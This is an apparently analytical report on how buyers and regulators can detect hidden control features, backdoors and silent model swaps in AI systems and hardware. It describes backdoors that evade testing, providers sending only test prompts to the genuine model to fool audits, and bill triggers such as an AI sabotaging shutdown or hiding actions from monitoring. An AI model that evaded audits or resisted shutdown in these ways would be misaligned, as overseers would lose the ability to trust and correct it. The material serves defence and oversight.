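Suppose a cloud company receives 10,000 GPUs and someone has altered 1% of them. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. But the company will find that chip only if its test can detect the alteration.

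| Share of chips altered | Test recognises every altered chip | Test recognises half | Test recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |

The percentages in the table are the chances that testing 300 chips reveals the problem. The buyer has to choose which chips to test, because a dishonest supplier would offer good ones. Inspectors also have to make sure the equipment is real. Avellar and Grunewald advise them to check that it works and that nobody has replaced the serial numbers. They describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of using fake servers with copied labels to hide from inspectors that the real ones had gone to China.

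Sampling doesn't protect a small buyer. A hospital with eight GPUs can examine all of them without destroying any, but an attacker who knows the delivery address needs to alter only one. The hospital can make such targeting harder by buying ordinary stock through a dealer who doesn't know who the customer is.

The most thorough test destroys the chip. Technicians remove the packaging, grind the chip down layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues at German research institutes tested this method on four chips. One team made 40 small changes to the design files, and another found 37 of them by comparing the files with the chips. The three it missed all involved the most modern chip, whose features were still several generations larger than those of a current GPU.

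Larger chips take much longer to image. The H100, a GPU from the H20's family, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. At 5 nanometres per pixel, one layer takes about 33 trillion pixels. A microscope that records 20 million pixels a second would need 19 days per layer, or more than seven months for a dozen layers. More microscopes would speed this up, but a buyer would still open only a few chips. If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of three has about a 3% chance of including an altered one.

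A planted circuit can also be tiny. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a chip with a backdoor that collected a little electric charge each time a certain wire switched. After enough rapid switches, it gave the attacker full control. Ordinary tests were unlikely to trigger it because they almost never switched the wire that often.

If Nvidia itself planted a circuit in every H20, a buyer would need to examine only one chip. But comparing chips with each other wouldn't reveal the circuit, and neither would comparing them with Nvidia's layout files if the circuit was in those files. A buyer who suspects the maker has to review the chip's original design, which engineers write as code, but makers rarely share these designs.

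The buyer would then have to show that the finished chip matches the reviewed design. Baker and colleagues list this, the hardware version of binary equivalence, among the open research problems. They think states could eventually detect hardware backdoors at scale, but they warn that security features built into chips face severe problems when the supplier isn't trusted, and that insecure chips may need replacing.

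Their alternative is to monitor chips from outside with devices that both sides have inspected. These would record the data passing between chips or the chips' power use, and compare it with the operator's declared work. Some could be added to existing hardware, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until the technology improves a lot. Scher and Thiergart also find most technical methods unready, though they think physical access to data centres can often make up for this.

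A buyer who owns the data centre already has that access and can also isolate the server to keep outside commands from reaching the GPU.

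## Control what changes after the system is accepted

Every check of the triage system covers only the version the engineers examined. New weights invalidate the results of the fixed prompts and the search for triggers, and a new program invalidates the source review. A changed remote setting can invalidate the traffic recording even if every file on the server has the same hash.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, the finding that the triage program contacts only its licence server could apply to version 4.2 with one settings file, and lapse when either changes. They also suggest combining occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with reviews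 after major releases and automated monitoring of settings.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the triage vendor switches to weekly updates, and each update has a 0.1% chance of adding an unwanted control feature. If *q* is that chance and *n* is the number of updates, the chance of at least one unwanted feature is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Over a year of 52 updates, this probability is 1 − 0.999⁵², or about 5%. The hospital can lower it by testing each update and rejecting any that fail.

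| Time in service | No tests | Tests that catch half | Tests that catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 years | 23% | 12% | 5.1% |
| 10 years | 41% | 23% | 9.9% |

The 0.1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. The formula also treats every update as an independent risk, but a vendor that is honest this week will probably be honest next week. The risk rises after events such as a change of owner or a new law in the vendor's country, so the hospital should repeat its deeper checks then.

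Installing fewer updates helps less than the formula suggests. A quarterly version contains 13 weeks of changes, so it still includes a feature that the vendor added in the third week and left in place. Waiting helps only if someone discovers the feature in the meantime.

### SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion. Whenever that system compiled the program, their tool replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and, from March 2020, sent it out as a normal update. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed it. US officials later said the intruders went on to compromise nine federal agencies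 and about 100 companies.

The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor that December, after finding a break-in on its own network. The update's signature was genuine, and the stored source code looked clean. An independent build from that code would have produced a different file, because the swap happened only on SolarWinds' server. A short trial would probably have missed the backdoor, which waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators and stayed inactive on some networks that looked like test labs.

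On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives small files that describe new threats. One of these files made Falcon try to read a 21st value when it had only 20, so it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and hospitals postponed operations.

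Many customers had chosen to stay a version or two behind to avoid problems like this. That setting covered the main program but not the threat files, so they received the faulty file anyway. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages and letting customers control when they arrive. The hospital should ask whether its version setting covers every kind of file the vendor sends.

Waiting one day to install updates would have protected a CrowdStrike customer. A SolarWinds customer who waited six months could still have installed the backdoor in September, three months before anyone found it. Delay works well against faults that appear quickly, but a hidden control feature may take longer to appear.

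### What each remedy costs

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Changes the hospital hasn't accepted | Known holes stay open, and the vendor may end support |
| Updates that the hospital fetches | The vendor choosing when the system changes | Staff have to follow the vendor's security notices |
| Test stage | Crashes and visible errors reaching patients | A spare server and some delay |
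| Repeated acceptance tests | Reliance on results for an old version | Staff time for every release |
| Approval by two parties | Changes by one insider or a thief with one key | Slower emergency repairs |
| Code held by a third party | Losing the system when the vendor stops | Fees, and regular trials of the deposit |
| Isolated operation | Commands from outside | Updates by hand and no remote support |

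Installing updates late can cause serious harm. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to spread around the world. According to Britain's National Audit Office, it disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, and the health service estimated that trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Most of the infected NHS machines ran a version of Windows that could have received the fix.

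The hospital can ask the vendor to ship security fixes separately from new features and new weights, so that testing the rest doesn't hold up urgent fixes. A fix for a flaw that attackers are already using might get one day of tests. New weights can usually wait a month, because keeping the old ones doesn't leave a security flaw in the server's software. If the vendor combines everything in one package, the hospital has to choose between running an untested model and leaving a known flaw unfixed.

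Repeating every test after each update takes a lot of staff time. If two engineers need five days for the full set, testing weekly updates takes 520 working days a year, more than two full-time jobs, and testing monthly updates takes 120. The hospital can save time by searching for triggers only when the weights change.

Under two-party approval, the triage server would accept only files signed by both the vendor and the hospital. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the social network X ran its chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the other on a bad update. A second approver might have stopped all three. But the hospital's approver can't judge a model by reading its weights, so the hospital's signature is useful only if the tests done before signing are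 good.

In an escrow arrangement, the vendor leaves its code with a third party, and the contract lets the hospital use it if the vendor goes out of business or cuts off service. The deposit has to include the weights, the build tools and any keys that the program checks, and someone should regularly build a working system from it. The hospital should choose a holder outside the vendor's jurisdiction, since a government that orders the vendor to stop service could also forbid a local holder to release the code. Chavez points out that a sanctions order overrides any contract, though such safeguards can slow a cutoff and make it harder to hide.

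Some cloud companies, including Google, sell a cloud that can run with no outside connection. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further for a developer's most sensitive models. It would put them on an isolated network and let only tested, signed code run on machines with direct access to the weights. It would also physically limit how fast data can leave those machines, so that a thief who got past the other defences couldn't copy the weights quickly. A hospital doesn't need all of this, but it could adopt the rule that nothing runs on the triage server until someone has tested and signed it.

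### How Apple makes changes to a cloud service visible

A hospital that rents a hosted model can't hold back an update, because the vendor changes files on its own computers. A vendor can make such changes visible, as Apple does with Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the service, explains that a new version of an ordinary cloud AI system could start recording sensitive data and outside researchers would have no way to notice.

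Apple's solution relies on a transparency log, a public record of releases that the company can only add to. Such logs usually work by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Deleting or changing an old entry changes the final hash, so anyone who kept an earlier copy can detect the change. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes.

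An iPhone uses the log before it sends any personal data:

1. Apple puts the measurements (hashes) of each software release in the log.
2. The iPhone gets a list of available servers, with a certificate for each and signed measurements of the software it is running.
3. The iPhone rejects any server whose certificate is invalid or whose measurements don't match a release in the log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only the servers it has accepted can read it.

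Apple also tries to prevent anyone from sending a particular user to a tampered server. An outside company relays each request and hides the phone's internet address, and the request carries a one-time credential that doesn't identify the user. The servers have no remote login, so Apple's administrators can't connect to one and copy data.

Outsiders can compare the published programs with the log and run them in a simulated server on a Mac. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple released some of the source code, including the part that checks servers' measurements, and offered rewards starting at $50,000 for security flaws. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over server setup and publishes the results.

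These measures still leave outsiders with gaps:

- **Time.** Apple may publish a program up to 90 days after logging it. A harmful release could handle requests for almost three months before researchers could examine it, although the log would preserve its hash.
- **Source code.** Apple publishes only part of it, so researchers have to work out much of the system from machine instructions.
- **Hardware.** Apple designs the chips and issues the certificates. An outside observer monitors the checks on new servers, but users can't repeat them.
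- **The phone.** Apple also writes the software that checks the servers, and could weaken that check in an iPhone update.
- **The model.** A matching hash shows which files are running, not what behaviour a model learned in training.

The log also does nothing to prevent a shutdown, since Apple can still close the service.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a log of every Google machine in the system. For software that could leak user data, the evidence must come from at least two independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) explains that an attacker who compromised only one of them, such as Intel, Nvidia or Google, couldn't break the check. The check protects well against a thief with one company's key, but less well against the US government, which has legal power over all three companies.

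Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. A buyer who tested the service in June might therefore have had fewer protections than the design describes.

### Confidential inference from other vendors

Confidential inference means running a model inside a protected part of the hardware, so that the computer's operator can't read the data. The hardware also provides signed evidence of what software is running inside. Microsoft previewed it in 2024 for a speech-to-text model on its Azure cloud. In 2025, Meta introduced a version for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced one for features on its Pixel phones. NVIDIA supplies Blackwell GPUs for Apple's expansion.

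These products mainly protect users' data, and the hardware has limits. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's protection depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, and that commercial designs don't claim to resist physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a processor and its memory and extract the keys that sign the evidence. Cloud operators have the physical access to their servers that this attack requires. In July 2026, Chavez judged that confidential computing was not yet a complete answer, especially for large-scale training.

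The hospital could still use such a service to control updates. If the signed evidence included the hash of the triage model's weights, the hospital's program could refuse to send patient notes to any version that the engineers hadn't tested. But the hospital would have no rankings if the vendor shut down the old version before the engineers had tested the new one, so the contract should require the vendor to keep the old version running for several weeks after each release.

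### Detect a changed model behind an unchanged name

When a hosted service provides no such evidence, the hospital can look for changes in the model's answers. One method compares the service with a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both and collect several answers from each. They score two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character, then calculate

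*D* = (average score within the trusted copy) + (average score within the service) − 2 × (average score between the two)

If the averages are 12, 12 and 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources run the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To find out whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups thousands of times and count how often *D* is 6 or higher.

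Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it typically caught about 77% of changes such as lower precision. They then tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Fewer than one of the 11 should be a false alarm. All four of Perplexity's services were among them. One differed from the real Llama about as much as Llama differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model.

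Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine providers disclosed using shortcuts that could change the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team disclosed this in the paper and published its code and data. The providers that failed may simply have been saving money or made a setup mistake.

The hospital can't get a trusted copy of a closed model, but it can compare today's answers with last week's. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 services from ten providers. Each time, they requested the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 services. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. When the team asked about earlier changes, two providers declined to give details and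 two didn't reply.

Chauvin and colleagues detected an average of 0.86 changes per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a service would have about a 58% chance of changing within a year. They didn't have the providers' records to confirm the changes. Their method can detect a single step of extra training, but it can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. It costs about $0.14 a year per service, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the numbers it needs.

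*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's ordinary answers. The tester looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. Tiny rounding differences then decide the answer, so repeated requests produce both words. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model starts giving only one of them.

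With a perfect tie between two words, an unchanged model gives the same word three times in a row 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five of a tester's prompts is about 0.1%, so that result strongly suggests a change. The team monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The old name still worked, so a customer who missed the notice would have got the other model without an error message.

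Vendors can also miss changes in their own services. The same paper cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the original model. The paper's method needs only one answer per prompt from the service, so testers can use ordinary-looking questions instead of repeating an odd one.

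Providers can also swap the model for only some requests. If the triage vendor did this for 1% of patients, 15 test requests would have about a 14% chance of including a swapped answer. To detect this, *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for harmless differences that affect all the answers, such as default instructions, then looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give. In its tests, this method could detect low rates of substitution with few requests.

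For AI agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools the model chooses in fixed situations, because small changes to the instructions rarely affect that choice. It detected when one model was swapped for the other in all 630 pairs it tested. If the triage system can order blood tests or call a specialist, the hospital could monitor those choices in the same way.

All of these methods would miss a filter that the provider adds for one customer or one phrase while leaving the model unchanged. The hospital should therefore send its tests through the same account that its nurses use, since a filter aimed at the hospital would not affect a tester with a different account.

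## What regulators demand, and when they refuse to rely on testing

A regulator has the same problem as the hospital, but it has to judge thousands of products that keep changing. It can't repeat a full set of tests on every version, so it has to decide what evidence to accept, from a signed statement to complete source code. Sometimes it bans a supplier because it thinks no evidence would be enough.

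### The US rule on connected cars relies on declarations

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles, cars that exchange data with the outside world by radio. It bars the sale of cars if the software that handles their outside communications, or that can drive them by itself, comes from a company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, so it already covered some cars on sale in 2026. A similar ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030.

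Carmakers show that they comply by sending the department a yearly declaration of conformity. They must investigate their suppliers, keep the evidence for ten years and hand it over on request. They don't have to submit code, and the department dropped a plan to make them submit bills of materials. A false declaration can lead to fines and criminal charges.

The declaration covers only who made the software, so a carmaker could truthfully declare that its driving software came from a firm in Ohio even if that firm had built a remote off switch into it. The rule also exempts most open-source software, so some Chinese code may stay in the car.

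### India tests cameras in laboratories

Since 9 April 2025, makers of internet-connected security cameras have needed approval from a government-authorised laboratory to sell new models in India. Reuters reported in May 2025 that makers had to submit hardware, software and source code for assessment. Officials could also inspect factories abroad. India was worried about spying through Chinese cameras, but the tests apply to makers from every country.

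Laboratory tests produce better evidence than declarations, but they are slow. Reuters reported that by late May 2025 the laboratories had completed tests for 35 applications, only one of them from a foreign company, while hundreds were waiting. Some makers warned the government that the delays would disrupt the market.

The laboratories also face the problems that Britain's Huawei centre had with matching products to code and keeping up with updates.

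### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act relies mostly on the maker

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most products with digital components sold in the European Union. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

Makers of most products will assess their own compliance, but firewalls and some other sensitive products will need an independent assessment. Makers also have to draw up a bill of materials, but need not publish it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

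The Act strengthens the update channel that buyers worry about. Security updates must install automatically by default where that makes sense for the product, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. Makers must also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible.

The hospital probably can't rely on these rules for its triage model. The Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules, and software that ranks emergency patients will usually count as a medical device. The hospital would have to require separate security updates in its contract.

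### The proposed EU levels look at ownership and supply chains

The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require government agencies to consider who could interfere with a provider when choosing one. More sensitive work would require higher levels of assurance, based on location, ownership and control. As Chavez describes the four levels, the lowest requires infrastructure located in the EU, and the highest requires a supply chain free of interference from other countries.

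Chavez expects the middle levels to shut out American providers because the US government has power over them, although the Commission could still certify some non-European providers. The proposal, which the Commission published in June 2026, can't take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

Ownership is easier to check than code and usually doesn't change with each update. But it doesn't show what the product does, and a European company could also hide a kill switch.

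| Evidence | Example | What it mainly establishes | After an update | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's declaration | US connected-vehicle rule | Where the software came from | Still holds if the suppliers are the same | Software ban in force from model year 2027 |
| Laboratory test with source code | India's camera rules | How the tested version behaves | Needs another check | In force since April 2025 |
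| Mostly self-assessment | Cyber Resilience Act | Whether the maker follows security rules | The maker has to keep complying | Reporting duties in force, most others from December 2027 |
| Ownership and supply-chain limits | Cloud and AI Development Act | Who could give the provider orders | Usually unchanged | Proposal |

### Why the US rejected a review of Kaspersky

In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the sale of Kaspersky's software in the US, although the Moscow antivirus company had offered much of what a suspicious buyer could ask for. Since 2018 it had let customers read its source code at special centres, and it had moved some data processing to Switzerland. The ban was the department's first under powers over foreign technology that date from 2019.

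Kaspersky had offered to process American users' data in the US and to let a trusted third party review the data its products collected and the updates it sent out. The department concluded that only a full ban would be enough, because the Russian government could direct the company's operations.

The department was also worried about what antivirus software can do. To find viruses, it needs access to nearly every file on a computer, and it can delete files or send suspicious ones to its maker for analysis. Kaspersky could also add malicious code through an update or withhold an update that customers needed.

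A third party could in principle have checked every update before release, but antivirus companies send out new virus descriptions many times a day. A week-long review of each one would leave customers unprotected against that week's new viruses, while a review lasting only minutes could miss a carefully hidden command. Reading the main program's source code wouldn't solve this, because the risk lay in what Kaspersky might send next.

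Kaspersky replied that the department had acted on the political climate and "theoretical concerns" without fully evaluating its products. The company had a point, since the ban didn't rest on a published finding of a backdoor in the software it sold to Americans. But a clean evaluation wouldn't have addressed the department's main concern, which was what Moscow could order the company to do later.

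The same argument can apply to suppliers from friendly countries, as the June shutoff of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The difference is how likely the buyer thinks such an order is, and laboratory tests can't measure that likelihood.

The department let Kaspersky update existing customers' software until 29 September 2024. That month, many American users found that Kaspersky had removed itself from their computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had arranged the switch so that customers wouldn't lose protection and said it had told them by email, but some were surprised. Although the switch wasn't malicious, it showed that Kaspersky could use an update to replace its entire product on customers' machines.

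Britain may soon have a similar power to exclude vendors. Government amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers order operators of essential services to stop using a vendor's products, or to remove, disable or modify them. A minister would have to judge that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" and that the order was necessary and proportionate. The amendments don't require a laboratory test.

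Under amendments in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, ministers would normally have to consult the vendor and give reasons for an order, but could skip both on national security grounds and forbid the operator to reveal the order. They could also make operators refer certain purchases for approval. A hospital might then spend months testing a triage system that ministers later rejected, so it should refer the purchase before paying for tests. The bill had reached its final stages in the House of Lords by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

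The Kaspersky decision is more useful to other buyers than China's questions about Nvidia's H20 or the Pentagon's file on Anthropic, because it lists specific powers that buyers can look for in other products.

### What an independent auditor would need to see

An audit is a middle option between trusting a vendor's declaration and excluding the vendor. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer deserves.

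- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly reports on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information, depends less on the company's own statements and looks at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
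- **AAL-3** would take fewer of the company's claims for granted and look more widely at its systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4** is the level at which auditors could rule out significant deception.

The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so a buyer who receives an audit report today should assume that a determined vendor could have deceived the auditor.

The scheme also covers four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. None of them clearly covers a developer that deliberately uses its own control against a customer. Unless the hospital asks for this to be included in the scope, the auditor could write an accurate report that never mentions the vendor's off switch.

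Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance records and staff, with more access for higher levels of assurance. An auditor checking for hidden control would need some of these, as well as more specific records.

| Question | Records the auditor would need | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Can the vendor stop the system? | Code for accounts and licences, lists of administrators, a supervised trial shutdown | A switch at a supplier outside the audit |
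| Can the vendor change the answers? | Training data and methods, standing instructions, filters for each customer | A trigger that the training records don't show |
| Can the vendor reach the data? | Access logs, support accounts, records of government demands | A demand that staff may not legally reveal |

Records of computing use can help with the second question. Suppose the triage vendor reports one training run for its June model, but its records show a second run of the same length a week later. The second run may have been a failed experiment or may have produced a different model for certain customers, so the auditor should ask to see the resulting weights.

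The vendor may refuse to let outsiders copy its weights or training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, but the hospital should still ask who paid for the audit.

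Governments may eventually give auditors access by law. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a US bill that would have the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the British government proposed a clause in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or customers in Britain.

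### Bills that would require an off switch

Some legislators want to require kill switches, which buyers are trying to rule out. These legislators mainly fear that an AI system will escape its developer's control, and the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 made that fear more concrete.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power in development, bring their company at least $500 million a year in revenue, and are offered through a hosted service or something similar. The company would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users' access and suspend individual accounts.

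The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown command, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage without its developer or operator intending it. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If it didn't, it could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

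Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no direct access to the developers' servers. The company would carry out the shutdown itself, but it couldn't lawfully refuse a valid order.

In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision with the companies. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass it quickly, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Neither bill had become law by the autumn, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

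In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar emergency powers in the House of Lords. The government resisted his amendment because "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

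### The case for and against a mandatory switch

Supporters of a kill-switch law argue that AI systems increasingly act on their own, and that a company should be able to stop one before it does serious harm. They want the government to be able to step in if the company hesitates. Buyers would also learn from a public law which events could lead to the switch's use.

Opponents doubt that the switch would work as intended. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, said the government was very unlikely to be able to stop a cyberattack this way. He also thinks companies might do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety. Senator Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

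Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear who would decide, what the switch would turn off, and when that would be justified. The House bill names the decision-maker and lists the triggers, but some are broad. An AI system that pursued an unintended goal and disobeyed its operator in a "high-stakes context" could qualify, even if nobody was hurt.

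The mandate would give the vendor of a hosted model little new power, because the vendor can already close accounts and shut down its servers. The main change would be that the government could legally require the vendor to do so.

The conflict with buyers is sharper when a model runs on the buyer's own machines. It's unclear whether the bill would require a vendor to be able to stop a copy on a customer's isolated server. If regulators decided that it did, the vendor would need a connection to that server, and the customer would lose its best protection against outside commands. Anthropic would need the kind of access to Claude Gov that it told the courts it didn't have.

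An off switch controlled by the customer would fit better. The hospital's own staff could stop the model on a valid government order, and the vendor would not need access. Under the British amendments on vendors, ministers would likewise order the operator to disable a product. But a customer might act too slowly in an emergency, or refuse.

### Check who can use the switch, and look for a second one

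Criminals and spies can also use a lawful control feature. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. The network's telephone exchanges contained a function for legal wiretaps, even though Vodafone Greece hadn't bought the software for managing it. The intruders planted a hidden program that used this function.

If a law makes a kill switch mandatory, the hospital should find out who can use it and how. The vendor should name the roles that can order a shutdown, say how many people must approve one, and show the log of past trial shutdowns. The hospital should also watch a trial shutdown on its spare server and record the command as it crosses the network.

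The engineers can then look for a second switch:

1. They remove or block the disclosed switch on the spare server, with the vendor's help if necessary.
2. They ask the vendor to send the shutdown command again and confirm that the system keeps running.
3. They repeat the earlier tests of dates, licences, connections and replaced parts.
4. They investigate anything that still stops the system, since the disclosed switch can't be the cause.

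A mandatory kill switch makes a hidden one easier to disguise. An encrypted message from the vendor to an isolated triage server would be a warning sign without the law, but under it the server might exchange such messages every hour, and one of them could carry a different command. The hospital should therefore insist on a separate, documented channel that carries only shutdown commands, in a format its staff can read.

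The hospital couldn't rely on the bill for this checking. After an emergency order, officials would verify that the company had carried it out. That would check whether the disclosed switch worked, but officials wouldn't necessarily look for other switches. Confidential information that companies submit would also be exempt from public disclosure, so a buyer couldn't count on seeing it.

### Contract terms that make a false declaration expensive

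The hospital can write its own declaration into the contract. The triage vendor would attach a complete list of control features, including support logins, licence checks, remote settings and any legally required switch, and a named executive would sign it. Any unlisted feature would breach the contract, even if the vendor called it a mistake. Without this term, the hospital would have to prove intent, which is often impossible from the code.

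The payment for a breach should reflect the chance of discovery. If hiding a feature is worth *V* to the vendor and the hospital has a chance *d* of finding it, the payment *P* deters a vendor who cares only about money when

*P* × *d* > *V*

Suppose the hidden feature is worth €2 million. If the hospital's tests would catch it 80% of the time, the penalty has to exceed €2.5 million. If they would catch it only 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed €20 million. Better tests therefore allow a smaller, more realistic penalty.

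A small vendor couldn't pay a €20 million penalty, and some courts refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the buyer's interest. Buyers can get around part of this problem by agreeing on the same terms. If 20 hospitals do this and one finds a hidden feature, the vendor owes all 20. They can also ask for a bank guarantee, so that the money is available if the vendor goes bankrupt.

Employees can make discovery more likely, since the person who built a hidden feature knows where it is. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims that it had sold US government agencies video surveillance software with known security flaws. A man who had worked for a Cisco partner brought the case, and US law gave him a share of the money. A private contract could similarly promise a reward to anyone who reports an undisclosed feature and forbid the vendor from punishing staff who do.

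Other terms can limit the damage when the declaration stops being true:

- The vendor has to update the list before each release, and the hospital may reject a release that adds a control feature.
- The vendor reports any government order that it may lawfully reveal.
- If the law forces the vendor to cut off service, the hospital gets a refund as well as the escrow copy.
- Every month, the vendor signs a statement that it has received no secret order affecting the hospital. If the statement stops arriving, the hospital treats that as a warning.

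The monthly statement, known as a warrant canary, is an attempt to get around secrecy laws, and a government could argue that a vendor breaks those laws by stopping it. It also fails if a government can legally force the vendor to keep signing.

No penalty is likely to deter a vendor whose government threatens its staff with prison. The terms work best against a company that would hide a feature for profit or convenience. If the hospital's main worry is a hostile state, it needs an isolated system or a different supplier.
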